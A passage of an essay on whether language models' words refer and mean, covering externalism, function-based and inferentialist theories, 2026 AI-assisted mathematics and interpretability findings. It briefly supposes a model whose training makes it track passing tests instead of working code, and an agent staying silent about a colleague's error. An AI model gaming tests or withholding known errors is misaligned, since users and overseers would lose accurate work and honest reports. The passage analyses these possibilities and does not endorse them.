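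In Kripke's account, somebody introduces a name, speakers pass it on, and a later speaker uses it. Somebody did name Feynman, and the model produces the name, so any difficulty is in the second step. Kripke required a speaker who picks up a name to intend to keep its reference, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have this intention. Mandelkern and Linzen's defenders can reply that models do have it, or that Kripke's requirement is too strong.

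Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's causal history cannot fix its reference without help from intentions or something like them. He asks why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen. The presence of H₂O when people began using the word doesn't explain this, because every drop also contained oxygen. Deferring to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water", might help, but chemists use the word differently in different situations. A chemist who wants warm water to heat a flask will take it from the tap, while one measuring the effects of different isotopes may need something much purer. An ordinary speaker would have to defer to the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that causal history alone can explain how she does it.

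Ostertag is right that a list of causes leaves something out. Early speakers presumably wanted a word for the stuff they drank and washed in, and purposes like these helped make "water" a word for the compound. But a four-year-old who asks for water doesn't have to rule out oxygen as the referent herself, because the community settled that long before she was born. Ostertag's argument shows that people's purposes must come into the history somewhere, but not that every later user has to supply them again, which an objection to machine reference would have to establish.

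### Training in place of naming

Cappelen and Dever agree that Kripke's account doesn't fit machines as it stands. Their example is an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a score of 550, so her bank turns down her mortgage application. The output seems to mean that she is a high risk. But SmartCredit has never pointed at high-risk borrowers and named them, and it doesn't intend to use words as other speakers have used them. Cappelen and Dever propose looking for a more general pattern of which human naming is one case. They think that training takes the place of naming for SmartCredit. People labeled past borrowers as high or low risk, and training adjusted the network to match the labels, which connected its outputs to the property of being high risk.

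The details of training might then affect what the outputs mean. Suppose a programmer labels three reliable borrowers "high risk" by mistake. The outputs might be about being high risk, or about being either high risk or one of those three people. The rule for scoring the network's answers may matter too. Say that a borrower really is high risk, and the network gives this a probability of only 0.01. One common rule, the Brier score, adds the squared errors for the two labels:

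(1 − 0.01)² + (0 − 0.99)² ≈ 1.960

Logarithmic loss, which developers also use in pretraining, gives −log₁₀(0.01) = 2. If the network is more confident in its mistake and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001, the Brier score rises to 1.996, an increase of less than 2 percent, while the logarithmic loss rises to 3, an increase of 50 percent. Training with logarithmic loss therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly, and the resulting network may sort people differently.

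Cappelen and Dever suggest settling such cases by choosing the theory of content that gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge. This is a sensible way to interpret a credit score, but it is less helpful for finding out whether a machine's words have meaning of their own, because a meaning that depends on what is useful to interpreters looks a lot like borrowed meaning.

### Butlin's medical chatbot

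In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin gave an argument that starts from what a system is for. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, discusses it as an example of a function-based theory of content. It goes roughly like this:

1. To understand "rash", a system must be able to represent rashes.
2. A state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing. This explains how representations can be wrong. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is failing to do its job.
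3. The functions of a system's parts depend on the function of the whole, which comes from what its makers designed or trained it to do.
4. A medical chatbot has the function of diagnosing patients and recommending what they should do. It needs accurate information about the patient's skin to do this well, so some of its states are likely to represent skin and rashes.
5. A pure language model has the function of continuing text. It needs information only about words, so it can represent the word "rash" but not rashes.

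An obvious objection is that pure language models seem to know things about the world. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, answered 64 percent of the questions on one trivia test without seeing any examples first. Asked who was king of England immediately before John, it may well answer "Richard I". Butlin replied that to give such answers, the model needs to represent only which sentences are common. He also denied that people could give a model new contents by using it as a quiz partner, since that use didn't shape the model.

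A chatbot that represents skin might still not have our concept of skin. Butlin thought it would need to be able to recombine its representations, so that if it could represent red skin and a green plant, it could also represent green skin. A chatbot that formed and tested hypotheses about its patients would probably have this ability. Deferring to people about how to use words would give it whatever else it needed to have our concept. If it called a mark made with a felt-tip pen a "tattoo", and changed how it used the word after the user corrected it, it would be doing what Burge's patient did. It could also keep track of headaches by relying on what patients tell it, much as someone who can't identify birdsong can learn that there are curlews nearby from a friend who recognizes their call.

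A chatbot's lack of a body need not prevent it from understanding words. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from infancy, wrote books in English. A person born without legs can understand a sentence about somebody kicking a penalty.

Butlin's distinction between chatbots and language models has aged in an interesting way. He expected the two to be different machines, but today's chatbots are language models that have had further training, including on tasks such as writing programs that pass tests. By Butlin's own reasoning, the function of such a model is no longer just to continue text. (Grindrod notes that Butlin has since modified his view.)

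The argument still doesn't give every word a meaning at once. Rewarding a model for working programs may give some of its states the function of tracking what programs do, but this has no obvious bearing on whether any of its states track rashes. Even for programs, it is unclear what the states represent. If a model is rewarded whenever the tests pass, its states might track whether the program works, or only whether it passes the tests. These can differ when the tests are bad, just as being high risk can differ from having the label "high risk" in Cappelen and Dever's example. One could argue that training on real tasks makes a model a system that has concepts, and that deference then fixes what its other words refer to, as it seems to fix what "elm" refers to for people who have never seen one.

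### The vector grounding problem

Harnad had asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that only shuffles them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same about networks that compute with vectors. How can a vector refer to dogs, without help from an outside interpreter, if the network only does arithmetic with it? They distinguish five things that people have called "grounding":

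- Referential grounding connects a representation of the word "dog" to actual dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of how dogs look, sound and feel.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do in a conversation to make sure they are using "dog" in the same way.
- Epistemic grounding connects the word to a store of facts about dogs.

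Coelho Mollo and Millière think only referential grounding solves the problem. An image of a dog in a computer and an entry in a database are just more representations, so someone still has to explain how they are about dogs. They make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.

In their view, a state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the state because it carries this information. The state must also have acquired the function of carrying that information through selection or learning. Certain cells in the visual cortex meet these conditions for edges. They respond to edges, the rest of the brain relies on these responses, and the cells evolved because of this role. When an optical illusion activates them where there is no edge, they misrepresent what is in front of the eye.

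Language models get their information about the world through people's writing, as most of us get ours about enriched uranium. The harder condition to meet is that a model's internal states have a function that involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue mainly from the training in which people compare a model's answers. In their simplified example, the judges consider only accuracy, so training favors internal states that help the model's answers fit the facts. This gives those states such a function, even if the model sometimes gets things wrong.

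Real judges, though, can reward only what they believe is accurate. If they share a false belief about uranium, training will favor answers that repeat it. The model's states could then be described as having the function of tracking the facts and sometimes failing, or as having the function of tracking what judges will approve of and succeeding. The choice between these descriptions makes no difference for most facts about uranium, because the judges are usually right, but it matters a great deal for what a model means by "true".

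Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough for a model's words to refer to things in the world. Because the same situation can be described in many ways, a network may predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing the descriptions. Their best example is a small network that learned only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its activations came to encode which squares were occupied, and when researchers altered those activations, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that games have unusually clear rules and claim only that something similar happens in limited areas of ordinary language.

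Grindrod objects that further training is a "relatively marginal procedure", and that it would be odd if it determined whether a model's words have meaning, since models that had only been pretrained were already writing impressive text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and meaning are separate matters, since quite simple animals have states that represent things. Their reply seems right. Grindrod's description has also become less accurate, because much of what the most advanced models can do in mathematics and programming now comes from further training.

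Coelho Mollo and Millière give history so much importance that, on their view, two networks with identical weights could differ in what they represent. If someone filled a network with random weights that happened to match a trained chatbot's exactly, the two would give the same answers to every question, but the random network's states would represent nothing, at least until it had some training of its own. The view therefore implies that researchers who study only a network's weights and activations can't fully establish what its states refer to.

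Cameras and robot bodies also matter less to reference than one might expect. SayCan, a 2022 system, used a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot. Its developers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the robot added nothing to what the model's words referred to. They think training a model directly on a robot's successes and failures, as RT-2's developers did, probably does add something.

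### Producers and consumers

Grindrod thinks all of this starts from the wrong kind of theory. Theories about how brain states represent edges are theories of mental content, but the question is whether a chatbot's words are meaningful. He therefore turns to theories of language, especially those that explain how speakers can rely on a system of words that already exists.

Gareth Evans, one of the philosophers Grindrod draws on, divided the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers deal directly with the thing named and can add to what people know about it, while consumers rely on information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we refer to Aristotle without difficulty. Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name,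 but Grindrod sets this requirement aside.

Evans had a good reason not to rely too heavily on the intention that Kripke required. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo seems to have applied it to the island by mistake, while intending to use it as others did. The name now refers to the island, so intending to keep a name's reference doesn't guarantee that it stays the same. The community's later use of the name can matter more.

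Grindrod's other source is Ruth Millikan, who compares words to tools that people keep copying because they work. "Rain" has survived because saying it helps speakers and hearers deal with rain. On her theory, a particular use of a word gets its meaning from this history, and the speaker's mental state at the time isn't essential. The word's usefulness plays no part when an ant happens to trace the letters r-a-i-n in the sand, but it helps explain why a language model writes "rain", since the model has learned from countless cases in which people used the word successfully. Grindrod denies that the same is true of a simple program that looks only at the previous word. But that program's statistics also come from successful uses, so it seems to differ from a language model only in degree.

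Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, argues that grounding comes in degrees. He imagines Papageno, who has grown up in a bare room with newspapers, books, a radio and a telephone, but no pictures. Papageno can presumably talk about elephants, though he has never seen one. This suggests that someone can talk about things they have never perceived, but Papageno has a human mind, so his case doesn't prove that a machine could do the same. Lyre thinks that language models have a similarly indirect connection with the world, and that they become more like members of the language community as people include them in more of their uses of language.

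This is some evidence against the idea that models are only consumers. An agent that finds a flaw in a program, tests it and writes the report everyone else relies on acts much more like a producer.

### "Gold" and "cooperate"

The community view works well for "gold". People used the word for thousands of years without knowing that gold is the element with 79 protons in its nucleus, and fool's gold was not gold even when everyone believed it was. Ostertag's problem arises here too, since every nugget is also a piece of metal and a yellow thing. But chemists and jewelers have by now settled what the word refers to, and they have tests for it. If a model's training text were full of mistakes about gold, the model might write many false sentences, but they would still be about gold.

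Cooperation has no hidden physical structure that someone could discover by examining examples of it, such as two people moving a sofa. There are also no experts on cooperation to whom everybody defers. A game theorist may call one of the two moves in a prisoner's dilemma "cooperating", and a biologist may use the word for behavior in bacteria, but neither has the authority to tell a manager that she was wrong to call an employee uncooperative.

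Social practices, as well as nature, can fix what a word refers to. People created contracts, but a man who thinks that all contracts have to be in writing is still wrong, and a lawyer can correct him. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention "democracy" and "university" as words that we learn through social practices. "Cooperate" is similar but has looser rules, which show up in what people accept as criticism and as an excuse. If I agree to help with a report, notice a serious error in your half and keep quiet, you can fairly complain that I wasn't cooperating. You would probably accept "I didn't notice the error" as an excuse, but "you never asked" would be a weaker one.

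A model that defers about "cooperate" has to be responsive to these standards. Suppose an agent keeps quiet about such an error because it thinks cooperating is the same as doing what others ask. If it accepts the criticism and then speaks up in other cases that the criticism covers, it probably meant cooperation all along and was mistaken about what it involves. This is hard to judge in practice because, as Leighton noted, a model may accept a correction and then make the same mistake in the next conversation. It may also accept corrections too easily. Someone who would believe any passerby about what "arthritis" means isn't deferring to doctors. One could therefore give the agent a false correction, such as that cooperating means letting the other side win, and see whether it objects.

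Because "cooperate" doesn't refer to something with a hidden nature, its meaning would change if everyone gradually started using it for doing as one is told. By contrast, if everyone started calling fool's gold "gold" by mistake, they would all be wrong, at least for a while. Grindrod allows that language models could change how a community uses a name if they had enough influence. A community that includes many machines might also come to share a meaning for a word like "cooperate" partly because people had picked it up from the machines.

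### The same reference with a different conception

If these views are right, a machine can refer to the same things we do, even if it conceives of them very differently. That would make it easier to instruct machines and correct their mistakes. When a model says something odd about cooperation, we could tell it that it is wrong about cooperation without first having to work out what else it might be talking about.

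But sharing a word's reference guarantees very little about what someone will do. Burge also described a man who believes that sofas are religious artifacts. Most externalists would say that he has the concept of a sofa but false beliefs about sofas. Those beliefs could still lead him to choose unsuitable furniture for a waiting room.

Externalists also disagree about how far a speaker's conception can differ from other people's before she no longer shares their concept. Some think that a sufficiently confused speaker doesn't share it, however willing she is to defer. Others think that certain concepts, such as those of pain and of how red looks, require having had the experience. If so, a machine without experiences couldn't share them by deferring to people who have had them. Some philosophers and linguists reject externalism itself. In *On the referential capacity of language models*,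 Baggio and Murphy answer Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, who look for meaning in the speaker's head. For internalists, the differences between a machine's conception and ours may be differences in meaning.

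## Meaning as a word's role among other words

Internalists have to explain what inside a speaker could give a word its meaning, and one answer is the word's links to other words. A language model's training text contains an enormous number of these links. If they are enough to give words meaning, the model needs neither a camera nor the right kind of history to mean something by its words.

### Counting a word's neighbors

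The distributional hypothesis, usually attributed to the linguist Zellig Harris, is that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings (Schüle 2024, *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*). J. R. Firth put it as a slogan in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!"

To turn the idea into numbers, one can count how often each word appears near certain others. These counts are invented:

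| | near "bark" | near "wash" | near "drive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| puppy | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 5 | 12 |

Each row is a vector. A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity. One multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the vector for "dog" has length 10, the one for "puppy" 5 and the one for "car" 13.

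- dog and puppy: (24 + 24 + 0) / (10 × 5) = 0.96
- dog and car: (0 + 30 + 0) / (10 × 13) ≈ 0.23

With counts like these, the result is 0 if two words share no neighbors and 1 if they have the same neighbors in the same proportions. Dividing by the lengths means it doesn't matter that "puppy" is rarer than "dog".

A language model learns its vectors while learning to predict tokens, rather than keeping a table like this. But the table still shows what similarity of use leaves out. "Hot" and "cold" both appear near "soup", "water" and "weather", so they would get a high score even though they are opposites. The score is also the same in both directions, so the figure of 0.96 doesn't reflect the fact that every puppy is a dog but not every dog is a puppy.

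### What follows from a sentence and what rules it out

Philosophers who say that a word's meaning is its role usually mean its role in inference, not just its associations with other words. The best-developed version of this view is Robert Brandom's inferentialism, which holds that understanding "apple" partly involves being ready to infer "this is a fruit" from "this is an apple". Wilfrid Sellars called this a material inference. It is good because of what the words mean, without the added premise that all apples are fruit. Meaning also depends on which claims are incompatible. Someone who says that an apple is green all over is no longer entitled to say that it is red. Brandom's theory is about what speakers ought to infer, which can differ from what they tend to infer.

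*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that theories of conceptual role have traditionally required sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. A model whose vectors match people's judgments of similarity has therefore met only part of the requirement. One could test for the rest by telling it that "florp" is a soup served only ice-cold, then asking whether anyone is likely to burn their tongue on it. "Florp" has never appeared near "burn", so the model has to work out the answer from the description. Today's models answer such questions easily, which suggests that they have more than a record of which words go together.

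### The case for meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that most words do not get their meaning from reference. Their best example is "postage stamp". A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. We can recognize all of these as stamps without having thought of them in advance, because we know that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that it will be delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people already linked "stamp" to "pay", so they could easily see that they could buy stamps with them.

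Similarly, most people can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they may know that *f = ma* and can infer that doubling the force on an object doubles its acceleration. The equation doesn't define any of the three terms by itself, but it relates them to one another, and it clearly means something even to someone who knows little else about them.

A model could learn such relations only if text contained evidence of them. Piantadosi and Hill think it does, because people's concepts helped produce the text. Similarly, astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill also mention a surprising mathematical result, that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with several dimensions from a record of one changing quantity. Nobody has shown that text meets the conditions for this, and they offer it mainly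 as a warning against relying on intuition about what text can't reveal. AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes, is a more practical example. It has never been given a zinc ion, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

People also get some of their concepts largely from words. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) point out in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that very few of us could have invented number words, though children learn them readily. Adults without number words struggle to represent exact quantities even if they live among people who count. It would be odd to call learning "seventeen" from its place among other number words a poor substitute for knowing the number more directly.

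Piantadosi and Hill's view is less radical than their paper's title, "Meaning without reference in large language models". They regard reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others. Some words do seem to need it. Before anyone knew chemistry, "water" could have had the same links to "river", "drink" and "rain" on Earth and on Putnam's imaginary planet while referring to different liquids. But if reference is part of a word's role, the role includes more than relations inside the speaker or the machine. The disagreement with externalists is then mostly about which words need reference. "Water" probably does, but it is less clear that "justice" does.

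### An inferentialist reading of language models

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) applies Brandom's theory to language models in detail. Programmers wrote rules of logic into older AI systems. A language model instead learns from text that apples are fruit, and that someone with twenty dollars can buy a twenty-dollar paperback. The second inference isn't logically valid, since there may be no bookshop nearby, but people accept it all the time. Arai and Tsugawa think models learn material inferences like these first, and acquire formal logic as a by-product.

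Brandom also tries to explain reference by relations among words. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", we can say what "it" stands for by pointing back to "that pig". Arai and Tsugawa examined this sentence in BERT, an earlier language model, and found that attention linked "it" strongly to the words "that" and "pig", with no actual pig involved.

They conclude that models trained only on text don't represent the world. They say that if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe it. No doubt it would, but so would a child whose teachers all told the same lie, and the child's false belief would still be about apples. The example shows only how much a model depends on the text it learns from.

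Arai and Tsugawa are frank about where the theory fits badly:

- Brandom reserves concepts for rational beings, and they leave open whether language models qualify.
- Inferentialism deals in separate propositions, while a network computes with continuous vectors. One response is to give up on propositions, and another is to look for them in the network's activations.
- Brandom treats assertion as the basic use of language. It is unclear whether anything in a model separates asserting from other uses, such as calling out "Yo!"
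- Brandom thinks that the world itself has a conceptual structure. This is hard to combine with their claim that models' words say nothing about the world.

Perception seems to me at least as serious a difficulty as any of these, although they don't think it affects their analysis. Brandom's inferentialism counts the move from seeing something red to saying "that's red". A model trained only on text fits a more extreme version, which Brandom rejects, where only moves between sentences count. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that even inferentialism has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world. The move from seeing to saying is a large part of what "red" is for, but it hardly matters for "therefore".

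### Use, and the life around it

Brandom's theory draws heavily on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that in many cases "the meaning of a word is its use in the language." Wittgenstein compared ways of speaking, such as giving orders, telling jokes and asking questions, to games. He also imagined that everyone has a box, calls whatever is in it a "beetle", and can't look into anyone else's box. People could still use "beetle" in conversation if the boxes held different things, or nothing, so the word's public meaning can't depend on what is in the box.

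This suggests a quick argument for machine understanding. If understanding a word is being able to use it properly, and language models use most words properly, then they understand most words. The argument doesn't require a private experience of understanding, just as the meaning of "beetle" in Wittgenstein's example doesn't depend on what is in anyone's box.

Wittgenstein illustrates the "use" of words with a builder who calls out "slab" or "beam" and an assistant who brings the right stone. Someone with a transcript of the builder's calls might learn to predict the next one without ever finding out that an assistant was supposed to fetch anything. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, distinguishes a word's co-text, which is the text around it, from its context, which also includes the situation, the speakers' purposes and the way of life to which they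 belong. Language models work with co-text, but by "use" Wittgenstein meant use in context.

Christopher Manning argued that someone who has never seen a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, but hears that it is like an oboe, grasps some of the word's meaning, and that language models learn meanings in the same way. Durt answers that the description helps us because we already understand words like "oboe", and that we could learn those words because we understood some of what was going on around us even before we could speak. A child can pick up "cat" from a single example because the furry animal is already part of her world.

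This is a good reason not to equate use with patterns in text. Durt goes further and says that adding sensors and motors would give a model only more co-text, because the data would just relate to other data. But the same argument would apply to a child, whose brain receives only nerve signals. What makes those signals more than data must be something about what she does with them and the life she leads. We can't tell from the format of a machine's inputs whether it has anything comparable. An agent that reads "fix the failing test", edits the program and runs the test again is doing what the builder's assistant does. It takes part in the practice that gives "test" its use, though not in most of the practices that surround "wedding". Durt himself thinks that patterns in text are so closely interwoven with human life that they can make up for much of the missing context.

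### If every inference counts

The problem of holism threatens any theory that explains meaning by role. Suppose a farmer infers from "that's a brown cow" that the animal is dangerous, and a visitor doesn't. If every inference affects meaning, they mean different things by "brown cow", so they can't disagree about whether brown cows are dangerous. Likewise, a person and a model that drew different conclusions from "Ann is cooperating with Ben" would mean different things by that sentence.

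Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that we understand "brown cow" by combining "brown" with "cow", and neither word has anything to do with danger. If brown cows are dangerous, that is a fact about cows, not about meaning. One response is that only some inferences belong to a word's meaning, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried". But W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody can clearly separate truths of meaning from truths of fact. Arai and Tsugawa add that a language model's training text contains both kinds of sentence, with no labels to distinguish them.

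Children, like models, aren't told which sentences are true by definition and which are ordinary beliefs about the world, yet they learn to treat the two differently. A farmer who thinks brown cows are bad-tempered would change his mind after meeting a few gentle ones. If a survey of bachelors included a married man, we would say he had been listed by mistake. One can describe both discoveries to a model and see whether it revises the belief about cows but questions the report of a married bachelor. This test can be informative even if the line between the two kinds of sentence isn't sharp.

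Another response is to accept that sameness of meaning comes in degrees. Piantadosi and Hill describe how the word "water" gained links to "hydrogen" and "oxygen" when chemists discovered that water is H₂O, but did not go from having no meaning to having one. On this view, a model and a person can mean nearly the same by a word, just as people before the discovery meant nearly the same by "water" as people after it.

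But measuring sameness of meaning with a single number may not be much use, because which inferences matter depends on what we need the word for. Suppose people draw ten inferences from "Ann is cooperating with Ben" and a model draws nine of them. That 90 percent agreement isn't very reassuring if the missing inference is that Ann will warn Ben about a serious mistake.

Comparing roles is also difficult because a word's role depends on the meanings of other words. If a person and a model both infer that Ann will help Ben, they agree only if they mean the same by "help", and the meaning of "help" depends on its own role. One solution is to compare all the words at once and look for the matching that preserves the most relations. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which researchers aligned the word vectors of different languages well enough to translate between them, without being told which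 words corresponded. So the comparison doesn't have to start from a word that both sides are known to understand in the same way.

### One pattern, several subjects

Matching patterns also has a weakness, because the same pattern can fit different things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of a circuit that obeys the rules for "and" can be extended to show this. Such a circuit gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high stands for true, the circuit computes "and", but if low stands for true, its output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the same circuit computes "or".

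Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means *and* only if it interacts in the right way with the symbols for true and false. But if we swap "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" throughout elementary logic, every rule still holds, so these relations alone can't settle which symbol means *and*. We can tell which is which because people generally try to assert what is true, a fact about how they use sentences that no table of relations between the symbols includes.

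Projective geometry has a similar case. In the projective plane, any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two lines meet in exactly one point. If you swap "point" and "line" in any theorem about this plane, you get another theorem. A system that had learned only these theorems could not tell which word referred to points.

In ordinary English, "point" and "line" are easy to tell apart, because people draw lines along rulers and sharpen pencils to a point. More text therefore rules out many wrong interpretations. But however much text we add, relations among words alone can't guarantee that the words are about our world and not something else with the same structure. Defenders of conceptual role can deal with this by appealing to something outside the text. They can count perception and action as part of a word's role, or say that the community's history determines what the words are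 about, as Søgaard's mixed view allows.

### Mathematics as the best case

The objection is weakest in mathematics. If a word's role is ever enough for its meaning, it should be enough for "prime number". Set theorists can define the number 2 as one set or as a quite different one, and the choice makes no difference to arithmetic as long as the numbers stand in the right relations. Similarly, any piece of wood can be the bishop in chess if the players move it as a bishop. The rules for mathematical terms are also unusually explicit, and people can find a mistake without seeing or touching anything the terms refer to.

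Two results from 2026 show how far language models can now go with such terms. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If this is never zero, one can reverse the map close to any point. The conjecture was that one can then reverse it everywhere, so that no two points land in the same place.

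In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, used the model Claude Fable 5, and that Akhil Mathew suggested the problem. Terence Tao explains the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It is a map in three variables whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (1, −3/2, 13/2), (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and (0, 0, −1/4) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

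Anyone with some patience can check this by hand, but finding it was harder. The determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant one, and all of them vanish. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find such a map. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The two-variable case is still open.

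Alpöge and the model worked together, so it is hard to tell how much of the insight was the model's. AI's contribution to the other result is clearer. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians had expected to spend years rewriting a proof in a form that a computer could check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. People sometimes told the agents what to work on next, but they wrote none of the mathematics themselves except the one-line statement of the theorem.

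Understanding must involve more than following rules, even here. Lean applies the rules for every term correctly, but hardly anyone would say it understands what an elliptic curve is. The agents also had to decide which statements were worth proving and look for counterexamples to those they doubted.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from AI agents' written reasoning. In one, an agent was checking a colleague's claim that an algebra has class number 2, meaning that certain objects associated with it fall into two classes. The agent seemed to remember that the number was 1. But by a formula, each class contributes a fraction of the form 1/*k*, with *k* a whole number, and here the fractions must add up to 5/12. No single such fraction equals 5/12, but 1/4 + 1/6 does. The agent noticed that 5/12 didn't fit a class number of 1, recalled a related fact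 about curves and settled on 2, so an inference exposed a mistaken association. In another excerpt, an agent traced a puzzling error to the name "Gamma", which Lean's library used both for a kind of group and for a well-known function. The agent distinguished the two by what each was for.

Claude chose most of these excerpts, and a model's written reasoning may not match what its network computed. But the finished proof doesn't depend on the excerpts, and it is strong evidence that the agents could use thousands of technical terms as their definitions require, including in statements nobody had written before. That is almost all the evidence someone could ask for if they think a mathematical term's meaning is its role in inference, but not if they think meaning requires consciousness or being answerable for what one says.

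"Grief" has a role in inference too. If a woman is grieving, she has probably lost someone, but we can't infer that she will cry at the funeral or that she won't laugh there. People have written about grief for thousands of years, and a model can get such inferences right. But no proof assistant will reject a false sentence about grief, and much of the word's role lies outside sentences. A widow says "I'm still grieving" because of what happens to her when she sees his coat in the hall, and a friend who hears it comes round and cooks dinner. A model may draw every correct conclusion from her remark without having anything like her grounds for making it.

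## What has been found inside language models

Most of the evidence so far has come from what models write. Researchers can also record a model's activations while it reads about a grieving widow, change some of them, and see whether it then writes something different. This lets them study whether anything in the network corresponds to a concept, and whether the network uses it.

### Concepts as directions

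The activation vector for one token at one layer picks out a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. In Wright's simplified map of animals, each axis stood for something, such as speed. In a real network, a single number usually rises for many unrelated things, and concepts seem to correspond to directions that combine many of the numbers. Suppose a layer had only three numbers and the direction for bridges was (0.6, 0.8, 0). To find how strongly a text activates this direction, one multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products:

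- activations (2, 1, 5): 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0
- activations (0, −1, 5): 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × (−1) + 0 × 5 = −0.8

At this layer, the model represents the text that scores 2.0 as much more related to bridges. The linear representation hypothesis is that models generally represent concepts this way. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular. But activating one concept then slightly activates others, which is called interference.

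If researchers know which concept they are looking for, they can collect texts with and without it and train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two groups apart using only the activations. They can also subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. If they don't know what to look for, they can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list of activations by combining a few directions from a very large set. They then look at which texts activate each direction. The directions the autoencoder learns are called features.

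A probe may find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, researchers may push the activations along a direction (called steering) or copy activations from one text into the processing of another. If a direction represents bridges and the network uses it, steering along it should change the output in a way related to bridges.

### A bridge, a board and a map

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take understanding something to mean seeing how its parts or instances are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding: connecting the many appearances of one thing, keeping track of the state of the world, and grasping a principle behind many facts.

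Their main example of connecting different appearances of the same thing is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the name "Golden Gate Bridge", to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages and to pictures. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. The researchers then held it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model normally replied that it was an AI with no physical form, but now it wrote "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its beautiful orange color.

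This is good evidence that a single internal state responds to very different inputs and that the model uses it. The pictures matter because we would not expect a state that tracked only words to respond to them. But we learn little from the experiment about how the model conceives of the bridge, and researchers still debate how reliably autoencoders find a network's own features. Autoencoders sometimes split what we would call one concept into several features.

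Beckmann and Queloz also use the Othello network as an example of keeping track of the world. Its predicted moves changed when researchers altered its record of the board. In Othello, a move can flip many discs to the other color, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. Simple probes for "black" and "white" did badly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained probes for "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, and these read the board almost perfectly. The network had tracked the board all along, but it sorted the discs by whether they belonged to that player, while the first researchers had sorted them by color.

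A model's mistakes can be misleading about what it has learned. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict a taxi's turns through Manhattan. The best one made legal turns 99 percent of the time, but the map they reconstructed from its output was full of impossible streets, and they concluded that it hadn't learned the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked at the network's activations and found directions for almost all of the 4,516 intersections. When they changed the taxi's encoded position to a place next to its destination, the network would make the turn that led there. The illegal turns happened mostly because the network lost track of where the taxi was, especially late in long rides when the destination was still far away. Strengthening the signal for the true position made illegal turns much less likely, so the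 network's trouble was more like a lack of skill than a false belief about Manhattan.

### Adding on a clock

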